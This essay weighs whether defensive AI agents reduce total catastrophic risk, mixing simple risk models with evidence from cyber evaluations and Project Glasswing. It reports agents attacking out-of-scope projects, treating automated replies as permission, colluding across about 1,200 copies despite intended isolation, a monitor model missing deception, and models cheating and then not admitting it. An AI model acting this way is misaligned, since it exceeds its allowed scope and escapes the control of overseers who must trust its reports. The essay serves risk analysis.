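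GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%, and the older GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, never did. Some runs ended while the agent was stuck on an earlier step, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

Clearer instructions helped a great deal. The team added one sentence to the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early tests, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Anyone who runs such an agent should include that sentence. But attacks still occurred in about 8% of runs, and a defensive agent might run thousands of times a day.

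In the same ten scenarios, before the extra sentence was added, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated reply, an instruction to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that a person probably hadn't written it. This seems partly encouraging, since a human operator could have said no. But asking for approval is no protection in a system that runs without anyone there to answer.

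The 29% is not an estimate of how Astra behaves in ordinary work. Souly and colleagues modelled their scenarios on earlier incidents, and they think the missing filters would have blocked much of what they saw. They also suspect that signs of the simulation caused some of the behaviour. OpenAI reports the opposite trend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks for its coding agent, Codex, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results could be right if Astra behaves better in everyday work but persists for longer when it is stuck. That persistence matters more in a defensive agent than in an office assistant, because a good attacker will give the defensive agent problems it can't easily solve.

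### Is collusion "readily" avoided?

Section 20 of Drexler's report is titled "Collusion among superintelligent oracles can readily be avoided" (an oracle is a system that answers questions). His conditions for preventing collusion compare with the July attack as follows.

| Condition that makes collusion harder | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| There are many systems | About 1,200 agents used the message board |
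| Collusion fails unless everyone joins | A small fraction of the agents launched was enough |
| The systems differ and have opposing objectives | About 95% of those involved were copies of one model, and all had the same kind of task |
| Each system makes one decision that others can't see | Agents read and answered one another's messages for days |
| The systems share little knowledge of their situation | Agents pooled what they learned |

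Only the first condition held, and without the others it was probably a disadvantage. With more agents, it was more likely that one would find a way to communicate, and there were more to help once it had. So the attack did not test the design Drexler proposed, in which diverse systems answer questions and criticise one another's answers, and it is not evidence against the idea that such systems would find it hard to collude.

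It does count against the word "readily". Drexler thought developers would choose safe arrangements anyway, for practical reasons, but running many copies of one model is cheaper than building many different ones, and a researcher told METR that the agents' training had in some cases included working with other agents. The isolation that Drexler took for granted also failed, although OpenAI had intended it. AISI saw something similar on a smaller scale in its July test, where one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. Starting every copy with an empty memory achieves little if the copies can keep notes on the internet.

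METR's investigation shows another problem with using one model to check another. The records were far too long for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, even though about 5% of the agents were copies of Sol. METR's staff found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it didn't make clear that a plainly deceptive act was deceptive. They saw no sign that Sol lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. A checker that is too charitable can let an attack through without colluding. Asking the agents whether they misbehaved is no substitute, because AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat at least sometimes, and the models didn't reliably admit it when asked.

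### How much access a defender needs

These cases are evidence mainly against the plan of taking the strongest general model and relying on a boundary to contain it. All of them involved general agents, not narrow tools, that people had told to attack something with the usual filters off. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the July attack. A program that sorts malicious files can't recruit other programs, and access to Hugging Face's servers wouldn't help a proof checker do its job. The tests also couldn't measure Scientist AI, which would not act at all.

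Some defensive jobs don't need that plan. An agent that repairs code can work almost as well on a copy of the code, without a network connection. But an agent that hunts an intruder has to be able to read, and perhaps shut down, machines on the network it protects, so its operators must give it much of the access an attacker would want to steal.

AISI responded to its own incident with finer controls on network access and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It now says good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". By 1 October it had made some of the security changes to its tests and said that work remained. These measures also make sense for a defensive agent, but they rely on people configuring complicated systems without mistakes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped to review the simulated network in AISI's December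 test, yet a router fault still let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI intended. Nothing left the test environment, but a similar fault in the boundary around a real defensive agent could let it out.

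## When does a defensive AI lower the total risk?

A defensive AI that might itself go badly wrong can still be worth running if it stops enough attacks. A short calculation can illustrate how many it would have to stop. All the numbers are invented, because nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

### A simple test

Suppose that over the next ten years there will be N serious attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that without the defensive AI each has a small chance q of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, which is about N·q when N·q is small.

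The system changes this in three ways. It may cause a catastrophe of its own, with chance f. It may help attackers, who can steal it, copy the methods behind it or get hold of a similar model, and this multiplies the number of attacks by a factor a. And it prevents a share e of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. With the system, the risk is about

f + a·N·q·(1 − e)

so the system lowers the total risk only if

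f < N·q·[1 − a(1 − e)]

Suppose attackers make ten attempts, each with a 0.5% chance of success, so the risk without the system is 5%. Suppose also that the system prevents 60% of the attacks that would have succeeded. If it gives attackers no help (a = 1), attacks still carry a 2% risk, and the system can add up to 3% of its own before it raises the total risk. If its spread increases attacks by half (a = 1.5), the limit is 2%. If attacks rise to two and a half times their original number (a = 2.5), the increase cancels the whole benefit, and even a perfectly safe system wouldn't lower the total risk.

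The limit on f also depends heavily on how good the defence is:

| Share of successful attacks prevented (e) | Limit on f if a = 1 | Limit on f if a = 1.5 | Limit on f if a = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | none allowed | none allowed |
| 60% | 3% | 2% | none allowed |
| 90% | 4.5% | 4.25% | 3.75% |

A modest increase in attacks can cancel out the benefit of a mediocre defence. If a defence stops 20% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, a 25% increase in attacks brings the number of successful ones back to its original level. A defence that stops 90% would still leave slightly fewer successful attacks than before, even if there were nine times as many attempts.

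These limits are break-even points, not acceptable levels of risk. In the most favourable of the 60% cases, a system with a 2.9% chance of causing a catastrophe would lower the total risk from 5% to 4.9%. For comparison, American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

That comparison comes from Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), whose *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does this kind of calculation more thoroughly. They multiply how often a chain of events starts by the chance that it runs to the end and by the harm it then does. They begin with the risk when attackers have little or no help from AI, ask experts for a range for each figure, and run simulations to see how the uncertainties combine. The simple test uses single numbers and leaves out the amount of harm, so it treats every catastrophe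 as equally bad.

Of the four terms, f is probably the hardest to estimate. Minor attacks are common enough that operators can count how many the system stops, though they still have to assume it would do as well against the worst ones. They would have no earlier cases of a catastrophe caused by the system itself, so they would have to estimate the chance of one from tests and small incidents. They also have an obvious interest in a low estimate.

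The approximation also becomes inaccurate when there are very many attempts. With 1,000 attempts instead of ten, the exact formula gives a 99% chance of catastrophe without the system. A perfectly safe system that gave attackers no help and stopped 60% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would reduce that chance only to about 86%.

### More than one route to catastrophe

The test treats all attacks as alike, but a general model that is good at computer security may also be good at virology. Suppose the 5% risk consists of 4% from attacks on software and 1% from engineered pathogens. A new model cuts the software risk by 60%, to 1.6%, but its spread triples the biological risk to 3%. The total is then 4.6%, which allows an f of only 0.4%, compared with 2.4% if we count only the software risk.

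This is a good reason to prefer narrow AI where it will do the job, since a tool that can only repair code leaves the biological risk at 1%. It is also a reason to estimate each route separately, as Murray and colleagues do, because a large loss on one route may not show in a single average if there is a gain on another.

Attackers can also change routes in response to the defence. In the earlier example, ten attempts each had a 0.5% chance of success. Suppose there is also an unused second route with a 0.4% chance, and the defence reduces the chance on the first route to 0.2%. If half the attackers switch, the total risk is 3% instead of 2%, so the defence prevents 40% of successful attacks rather than 60%. If all of them switch, it prevents only 20%. Even a perfect defence of the first route can't reduce the risk below 4% if every attacker is free to take the second.

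*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) finds something similar in a mathematical model of attacks on the financial system. The model's attackers have a fixed amount of effort, so better detection pushes them towards attacks that do irreversible damage. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

Some attackers will give up. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender who first decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing the damage after a break-in. The attacker sees this and then decides how hard to search for flaws. If the defender spends enough, searching is no longer worthwhile and the attacker stops, which in the simple test would make *a* smaller than 1. This seems a fair description of criminals who want money.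 It is less reassuring about someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, for whom a single success may be worth any number of failures.

### Would the danger have come anyway?

The factor a should count only attacks that would not have happened without the system. Developers often point out, correctly, that if they don't release a capable model, somebody else soon will. Suppose a competitor would release an equally capable model six months later, and either model would increase attacks by half. Over ten years, the first developer is responsible for only six months of extra attacks, so a is 1.025.

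But the same reasoning shrinks the benefit. If the competitor's model would be just as good for defence, the first developer can claim credit for only six months of protection. In the case where the system could carry a 2% risk of its own, the extra risk it can add without raising the total falls to 0.1%, because six months is a twentieth of ten years. A developer who says that the danger was coming anyway should therefore explain why the competitor's model wouldn't have provided the same protection.

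A defensive AI can lower the total risk if the first developer gives it to hospitals and software maintainers before anyone else, and a competitor would otherwise have published its own model to everybody at once. How much it lowers the risk depends on how soon open-weight models catch up.

### Defences that fail together

Suppose a bank uses AI to screen incoming files, watch its network and check changes to its accounts, and each of these defences stops 60% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of attacks get past all three, so e is about 94%. Together they would lower the total risk even if there were two and a half times as many attacks, as long as f stayed under 4.2%. But if all three run on the same model and miss the same attacks, e is only 60%, and the same rise in attacks would bring the limit on f down to zero.

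Real defences will usually fall between these extremes. Suppose 5% of attacks use a trick that fools the underlying model wherever it runs. At least 5% of attacks will then get through, however many layers of the same model the bank adds. Nagaraj and Lee prove more generally that when a large group of agents is built on one model, the shared fault sets a minimum level of risk that doesn't fall as the group grows.

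They also point out that a shared model makes a better target, because an attacker gains more when more organisations use it, while the effort needed to find the trick may stay the same. So if every bank buys the same defensive AI, e falls and a may rise as well. No single bank has much reason to choose a different model, because much of the benefit would go to the other banks. They propose limiting dependence on any one model before something goes wrong.

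*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that a weakness shared by many AI safety methods is much more worrying than one that affects a single method. For example, an AI that only pretends to share human aims might pass every test that relies on observing its behavior.

That would also make the test less reliable, because adding f to the other risks assumes that the other defences keep working as before if the defensive AI goes wrong. But a misaligned defender would know where the weak points are, and the organisation may have dismissed the people who used to do its job. Its users would therefore have the least protection, from it or from anyone else, when it turned on them.

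### How the balance shifts as both sides improve

So far e has been a fixed number, but it changes as attackers and defenders spend more or get better tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe show how in their model of software flaws. Let a program contain V flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, and the chance of that is 1 − D/V. The attacker can therefore expect to end up with

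A × (1 − D/V)

usable flaws. Their example is a program with ten flaws. If both sides always have equally good tools, the attacker does best in the middle:

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

The attacker gains at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this rise and fall offensive-then-defensive scaling, and find the same pattern in ground invasions. France's Maginot Line, for example, covered only part of the eastern border, partly because of the cost, and the Germans exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have defended itself notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

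If this is right, a modest improvement in tools on both sides can make things worse even though a large one would make them better. A small trial in which an AI flaw-finder helps attackers more than defenders therefore doesn't show that flaw-finders favour attackers in the long run. But it is equally possible that defenders never get past the middle of the table.

One of the model's strong assumptions is that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. If both find the same five, the attacker has none left to exploit, compared with 2.5 when the discoveries are unrelated. So defenders can benefit from having the same tools as their attackers, even though it is bad for them to have the same tools as one another.

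Another assumption is that nobody adds new flaws. If programmers keep adding them, the defender wins in the long run only by finding flaws faster than programmers create them. Majumdar and Chavan work this out for attacks on AI systems themselves, such as hidden instructions in a document that an AI assistant reads. They assume that each remaining attack has some minimum chance of being found in each round of testing, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them. If the list of possible attacks is finite, the defender will eventually find and repair them all. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, their formula gives at least a 95% chance of finding them all within 991 rounds.

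If the list keeps growing, the guarantee is much weaker. The defender will eventually deal with any particular attack, but there may never be a day on which no attack works. The list does grow as AI systems read longer documents and use more tools. The assumption about updates is also doubtful, since further training can weaken a model's existing safeguards.

Some contests never shift in the defender's favour as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of missiles fired at a warship. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping its target, then on average three out of ten missiles get through. Doubling the number of missiles and interceptors doubles the damage. The ship can't build a complete wall of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

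It is useful to ask whether a defensive AI could ever cover every gap. It perhaps could for a single program, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to deceive a person or alter a virus. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave scam messages and pathogens for later work.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a more pessimistic model, in which attackers use AI both to strengthen their attacks and to wear down existing defences. It takes the ratio of what one more unit of spending achieves for each side. If the attacker's spending stays the same, this ratio moves in the attacker's favour as the defender spends more, because there is more defence to wear down. For defenders who already have a large lead, the next million dollars may therefore buy less protection than the last.

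Even if defenders as a whole do well, some will lag behind. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's idea to organisations that are slow to improve their security. They benefit somewhat from large technology companies' spending on security, for instance when Apple makes its phones safer, but many also have software of their own that nobody else will fix. A bank may be near the bottom of the table while the local hospital is still in the middle, and the same AI tool would then help the bank and endanger the hospital.

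### Which side gets there first

The table assumes that both sides improve together. If the defender can find eight of the ten flaws while the attacker can find only two, the attacker ends up with 0.4 usable flaws. If the attacker can find eight and the defender only two, the attacker ends up with 6.4. The two cases differ only in who had the technology first, which is why Bostrom wanted people to influence the order in which technologies arrive.

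AI could change that order by speeding up its own development. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), if automating AI research speeds up defensive uses more than dangerous ones, people will have better defences by the time a given danger appears. These defensive uses include forecasts of when and how someone might attack. But safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. The paper recommends that companies track whether automation is helping safety research as much as it helps research into new capabilities.

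Attackers and defenders can gain a dual-use ability on the same day, so there may be no order of discovery to influence. Chan and colleagues say the question is then whether defenders can put the ability to use before harmful uses spread. Deploying a defence usually takes much longer than finding it, as with the slow patches and vaccines that worry PauseAI. AI may cut the search for a flaw from months to hours but barely shorten the time needed to test and install the repair, especially on hospital equipment that staff can't easily switch off.

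The delay can reverse the result of the test. The system that prevents 60% of successful attacks but increases attempts by half lowers the total risk from 5% to 3% if the defence is in place from the start. But attackers might benefit at once while the defence takes five years to install. If the attempts are spread evenly over ten years, the risk is then 3.75% from the first five years and 1.5% from the last five. The total of 5.25% is higher than the risk without the system. If the developers could keep the system from attackers until the defence was in place, the total would be 4%.

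A company that gives defenders early access should consider how long it takes to install repairs as well as to find flaws. A month may be enough to find a thousand flaws but far too short to repair them. Publishing the repairs can also help attackers for a while, because a repair often shows where the flaw was.

A head start also helps defenders less if everyone will soon reach the same level. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out that defenders can't rely on having the better model when a field nears a ceiling on performance. If models at that ceiling favour attack, early access only delays the problem, unless defenders use the time to build lasting defences.

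A fast response after an attack also helps, though in a catastrophe it may come too late. In Majumdar and Chavan's simulations, faster repair can shorten a break-in without making break-ins any rarer. That helps if the intruder is slowly copying files, but it does little once somebody has released a pathogen. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no amount of monitoring can make up for a lack of prevention when the harm is irreversible. This follows almost directly from their assumption that review can't catch the irreversible action in time. A monitor that blocks the action before it happens can still help, and it makes sense to count that as prevention.

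### Does protection make the eventual failure worse?

The test treats every catastrophe as equally bad, but the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI safety* that protective measures can make the eventual catastrophe worse. By analogy, a rock climber who is certain to fall might ask for chalk to improve her grip when she is four feet up. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, which might then kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

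They think AI may be in the same position, and their argument has four assumptions:

1. AI will have a serious failure at some point. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
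4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make matters worse.

It follows that we shouldn't take the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle, hoping readers will work out which assumption to give up. They don't extend it to safety in general, since locking your front door, for example, doesn't make burglars more dangerous.

The third assumption is more plausible than it may sound. *Notes on risk compensation* models an AI company that cares about the chance that its system causes no catastrophe and how much it gains if there is none. More safety work makes any given system less risky, and the company may respond by building a more powerful one. New safeguards will encourage this if fear of a catastrophe was holding the company back, but they will make little difference to what it builds if it was already building as fast as its money and computers allowed.

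The first assumption is much harder to accept, because most safety measures are mainly meant to reduce the chance of failure. Without it, we have to multiply the chance of failure by the harm a failure would cause. A measure that halves the chance but triples the deaths from a failure would raise the expected number of deaths by half. If it cut the chance to a fifth and still tripled the deaths, the expected number would fall by 40%. The argument is then a good reason to be wary of weak safety measures, but not a case against safety measures in general.

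Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and they doubt that it can, for three reasons. Fallible people have to carry out every measure. Each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if AI helps both sides equally, the balance will fluctuate, so the danger will sooner or later be briefly ahead. These are reasons to expect a failure eventually, but they don't show that failure will come whatever we do, or that the years before it are worth nothing.

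A different reply is that we should care about the total harm, not only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues themselves describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, when we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but obviously we should save it. They answer that AI is less predictable, since the loss of the village might lead people to protect the town. That is true, but their argument then depends on small disasters teaching us enough to prevent large ones.

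People sometimes learn from incidents without anyone being harmed. AISI tightened its own tests after an incident in which it found no resulting harm. But it would be reckless to leave hospitals unprotected in the hope that everyone would learn from the result.

The reply that matters most for defensive AI is that we can reduce the damage from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this could save us from the worst outcomes, but they don't object to ordinary measures, such as an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI has spread, unless these encourage people to build more powerful AI faster. They also grant that fixing handles to the cliff could be a great idea, because although handles let the climber get higher, she can also grab them as she falls.

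Many of the defences in this debate, such as vaccine stocks, offline backups and repaired software, reduce the harm from an AI failure whatever its cause, and they don't make any AI more powerful. The argument that safety measures can increase risk applies better to guardrails and monitoring that let a company release an agent it would otherwise have held back. A defensive agent could have both effects. It might repair a hospital's software, and its success might attract funding for a stronger and less predictable successor. Cappelen and colleagues raise the possibility that if AI seems safe, it will attract funding, and dangerous AI may arrive sooner.

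A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that Cappelen and colleagues overlook the measure many worried people want, which is a pause. A pause keeps the climber where she is, so the third assumption fails. This objection seems right, but it leaves open whether anyone could enforce a pause. The paper does mention bans on some kinds of AI research as one possible conclusion.

### Conditions for a net reduction in risk

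A defensive AI is likely to lower the total risk if it meets these conditions:

- The danger without it (N·q) is large. If that risk is only 0.1%, no system with a higher chance than that of causing a catastrophe can be worth running.
- Its own risk (f) is well below the break-even point, on evidence that doesn't come only from its developer, and its users would still have other defences if it failed.
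- It adds few attacks (a) that would not have happened anyway, including attacks of kinds it has nothing to do with.
- It prevents a large share of catastrophes (e) even after attackers have adapted, and it doesn't have the same weaknesses as the other defences.
- The protection (e) is in place before the extra attacks (a) begin.

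## Has AI helped defenders more than attackers in computer security?

Computer security is the best place to test those conditions, because attackers and defenders need the same skill, which AI already has. Both also leave records, since open-source projects publish their repairs and security companies list the flaws that attackers have used.

### From a flaw to a repair or a break-in

Finding a software flaw protects users only after someone has confirmed that it is real, written a fix, sent it to everyone who uses the software and got them to install it. An attacker has less to do. After finding a flaw, he writes an exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in), then spreads through the victim's network or moves on to other victims.

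AI has sped up the search for flaws more than any other step. A model can also often write an input that crashes the program, which helps confirm the flaw, and it can draft a repair. But the program's maintainers still have to decide whether the crash matters and whether the repair breaks something else, and then thousands of other people have to install it.

Attackers can skip most of this checking. An exploit that fails nine times out of ten may still be good enough, and attackers can practise on their own copies of the software. But better tools for finding flaws don't help with their other bottlenecks, such as negotiating a ransom and laundering the money.

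Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, but in practice the flaw stays open until users install the repair. This delay matters a great deal. Suppose a program has ten flaws, of which the defender finds eight and the attacker finds five. If users install all eight repairs, the attacker can expect to have one usable flaw. If they install only one, the attacker can expect to have 4.5.

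### Competitions and Google's repair tool

The 77% figure in the *International AI Safety Report* comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, concluded in August 2025. DARPA planted flaws in real open-source programs, about 54 million lines of code in all, and seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair them without human help. By DARPA's final count, the systems together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%), more than any single system did. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

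This was good evidence that software could do the whole job, from finding flaws to repairing them. It was weaker evidence about ordinary practice, where a volunteer maintaining a program doesn't know in advance where the flaws are and has no ready way to check a repair. The organisers knew where the planted flaws were and could score each repair at once.

Google went further with CodeMender, an AI agent that both finds and repairs flaws in code. Google reported in October 2025 that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. That is a small number, but the projects had accepted the fixes. Google's researchers reviewed each fix before sending it, so their time still limited the total.

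### What Project Glasswing found and what it fixed

The most detailed public figures come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to let selected organisations search their own software for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

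Mozilla's result is the most convincing. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. It controls the code and can send repairs straight to its users, so it could quickly complete most of the steps between finding a flaw and protecting users from it.

By October the totals were much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic had found 5,500 more in its own search of open-source software. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the partner figures came from 33 organisations and that over 9,300 patches had come out. That is about seven patches for every hundred flaws, though one patch can repair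 several flaws. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners supplied figures. That multiplier is doubtful, because the partners that supplied figures may well have had the most to report.

Outsiders can check the open-source part more closely. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that counts flaws at each stage:

| Stage | Count at 2 November 2026 |
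|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |
| Repairs installed by users | Not counted |

By November, maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May they had repaired 75 of 530 high- or critical-severity flaws (14%). The November figure includes minor flaws and many recent reports, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that repairs are catching up. Anthropic also said in May that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but that average presumably leaves out the large majority that were still unpatched.

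Part of the queue is at Anthropic. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside review, so only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws had reached a maintainer after review. Some of the other confirmed flaws will be duplicates, but Anthropic, which calls human review "the rate limiting step", says many are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

### The argument over the numbers

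In November, VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, published a much harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, just 15 of them since September. Poireault's coverage, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), also led with the figure of 217.

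Both figures in the comparison are misleading. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a repair. The 37,966 are unreviewed candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, so nobody should expect a patch for each one.

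VulnCheck also took the sudden rise in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670 in two months, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports sat in a queue. But the ledger defines a duplicate as a flaw that turns out to be the same as another of Anthropic's own findings. The rise therefore makes the original total look inflated, but it is little evidence of whether attackers or anyone else had found the same flaws.

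VulnCheck's point about false alarms is stronger. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about 17% of the total, and Anthropic sends them the flaws that look most serious first. Their confirmed total also includes flaws that were already known and flaws that maintainers won't fix. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. They rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to judge nine. Curl is unusually well checked, so more of the reports sent to other projects may be valid, but maintainers clearly can't rely on the 94% figure to predict how many will be.

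Claude also overstates how serious its findings are. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Inflated ratings do harm by moving minor flaws ahead of serious ones in the queue.

These burdens often fall on volunteers. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes a message in which the developer Jeremy Stanley described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people searching for flaws with AI. He also saw maintainers using AI to write repairs. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, which saves its team work but lets attackers read about these flaws before a repair exists.

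Earlier in the year, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic now publishes details of each open-source flaw once its disclosure period ends, which partly answers the complaint about trust, but outsiders still can't check the 129,000 flaws reported by its partners.

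### Where repairs move faster

Companies that repair their own code can patch flaws faster than open-source projects. Anthropic says customers used its Claude Opus 4.7 model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they didn't have to wait for outside volunteers. This suggests that open-source repairs are slow more because they depend on volunteers than because AI is limited in its ability to write patches.

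IBM and Red Hat are trying to make security fixes easier to install. They say they have found and fixed more than 400 unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries, which are ready-made code that other programs rely on. According to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026), they adapt each fix to the old version a customer already runs, so the customer can install it without first upgrading everything else, which removes a common reason for delay. But the companies haven't named the libraries or said how serious the flaws were, and anyone outside the programme has to wait for the public fix.

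Some defences don't depend on a patch. Requiring a second proof of identity at login can stop an intruder who has stolen a password, and good logs help a security team notice one who gets in. Mythos Preview also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account. This is one case, reported by the developer, but it shows a use of AI that doesn't add to a maintainer's workload.

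### What AI can do for attackers

The UK's AISI tests AI models' attack skills on simulated company networks called ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

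A newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts in May. With so few attempts, that rise could be chance. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which is more significant because AISI had never seen a model complete it before. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

These networks are easier targets than a well-run company's. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI notes that nobody is defending it and that the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. If a security team had just a 5% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps, independently of the others, an intruder would finish unnoticed only about 19% of the time (0.95³²). AISI's December test on a hardened network partly addressed this objection, but it had no human defenders either.

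AISI also tracks the length of tasks the best models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. At the earlier rate the length would grow almost threefold in a year, and at the later rate almost sixfold.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI couldn't say whether this was a single jump or a new trend. The models had also begun to exceed what AISI's tests could measure. Defenders can use the same skill, so these doubling times show that the contest is speeding up but not which side is winning.

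Real attackers have also used AI. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few decisions. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Some of the passwords Claude listed as obtained didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Earlier that year, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

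Both accounts come from a company monitoring its own service. Attackers who run open-weight models leave no such record, so the public cases probably understate how much attackers use AI. The cases also don't show how many of the victims would have escaped if the attackers hadn't used AI.

### Should defenders train AI to attack?

Some researchers think defenders should deliberately build the attacker's tools. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that AI will change which victims are worth attacking. An attack pays on average only if

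chance of success > cost of the attempt ÷ gain from a success

Suppose, using invented figures, that a small firm would pay a $2,000 ransom. A criminal who needs $5,000 of expert labour for each attempt will not attack it. If an AI agent can make each attempt for $10, the attacks break even if one in 200 succeeds, so the agent doesn't have to be a very good hacker. It can then try thousands of small firms, few of which have ever had to defend themselves against an attack designed for them.

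Zhuo and colleagues argue that developers' safeguards won't prevent this. Removing dangerous examples from the training data doesn't stop a model from reasoning its way to an attack. A model trained to refuse may still carry out an attack that is split into steps that each look harmless. And anyone with an open-weight model can train the refusals away. Defenders therefore need agents that can predict how an attack would unfold, as human security testers do when a company hires them to break into its systems.

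They propose better tests that cover a whole attack, agents trained specifically to find and exploit flaws, and rules that confine those agents to audited test networks. Developers would use what the agents learn to train other agents that can only defend.

The best argument for this is that maintainers have thousands of reports and too little time. A working exploit shows that a flaw is real and worth fixing first, so it is much harder to dismiss than a report of a possible crash. Glasswing has since made this argument stronger. For example, Mythos Preview built an exploit for a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The exploit would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine.

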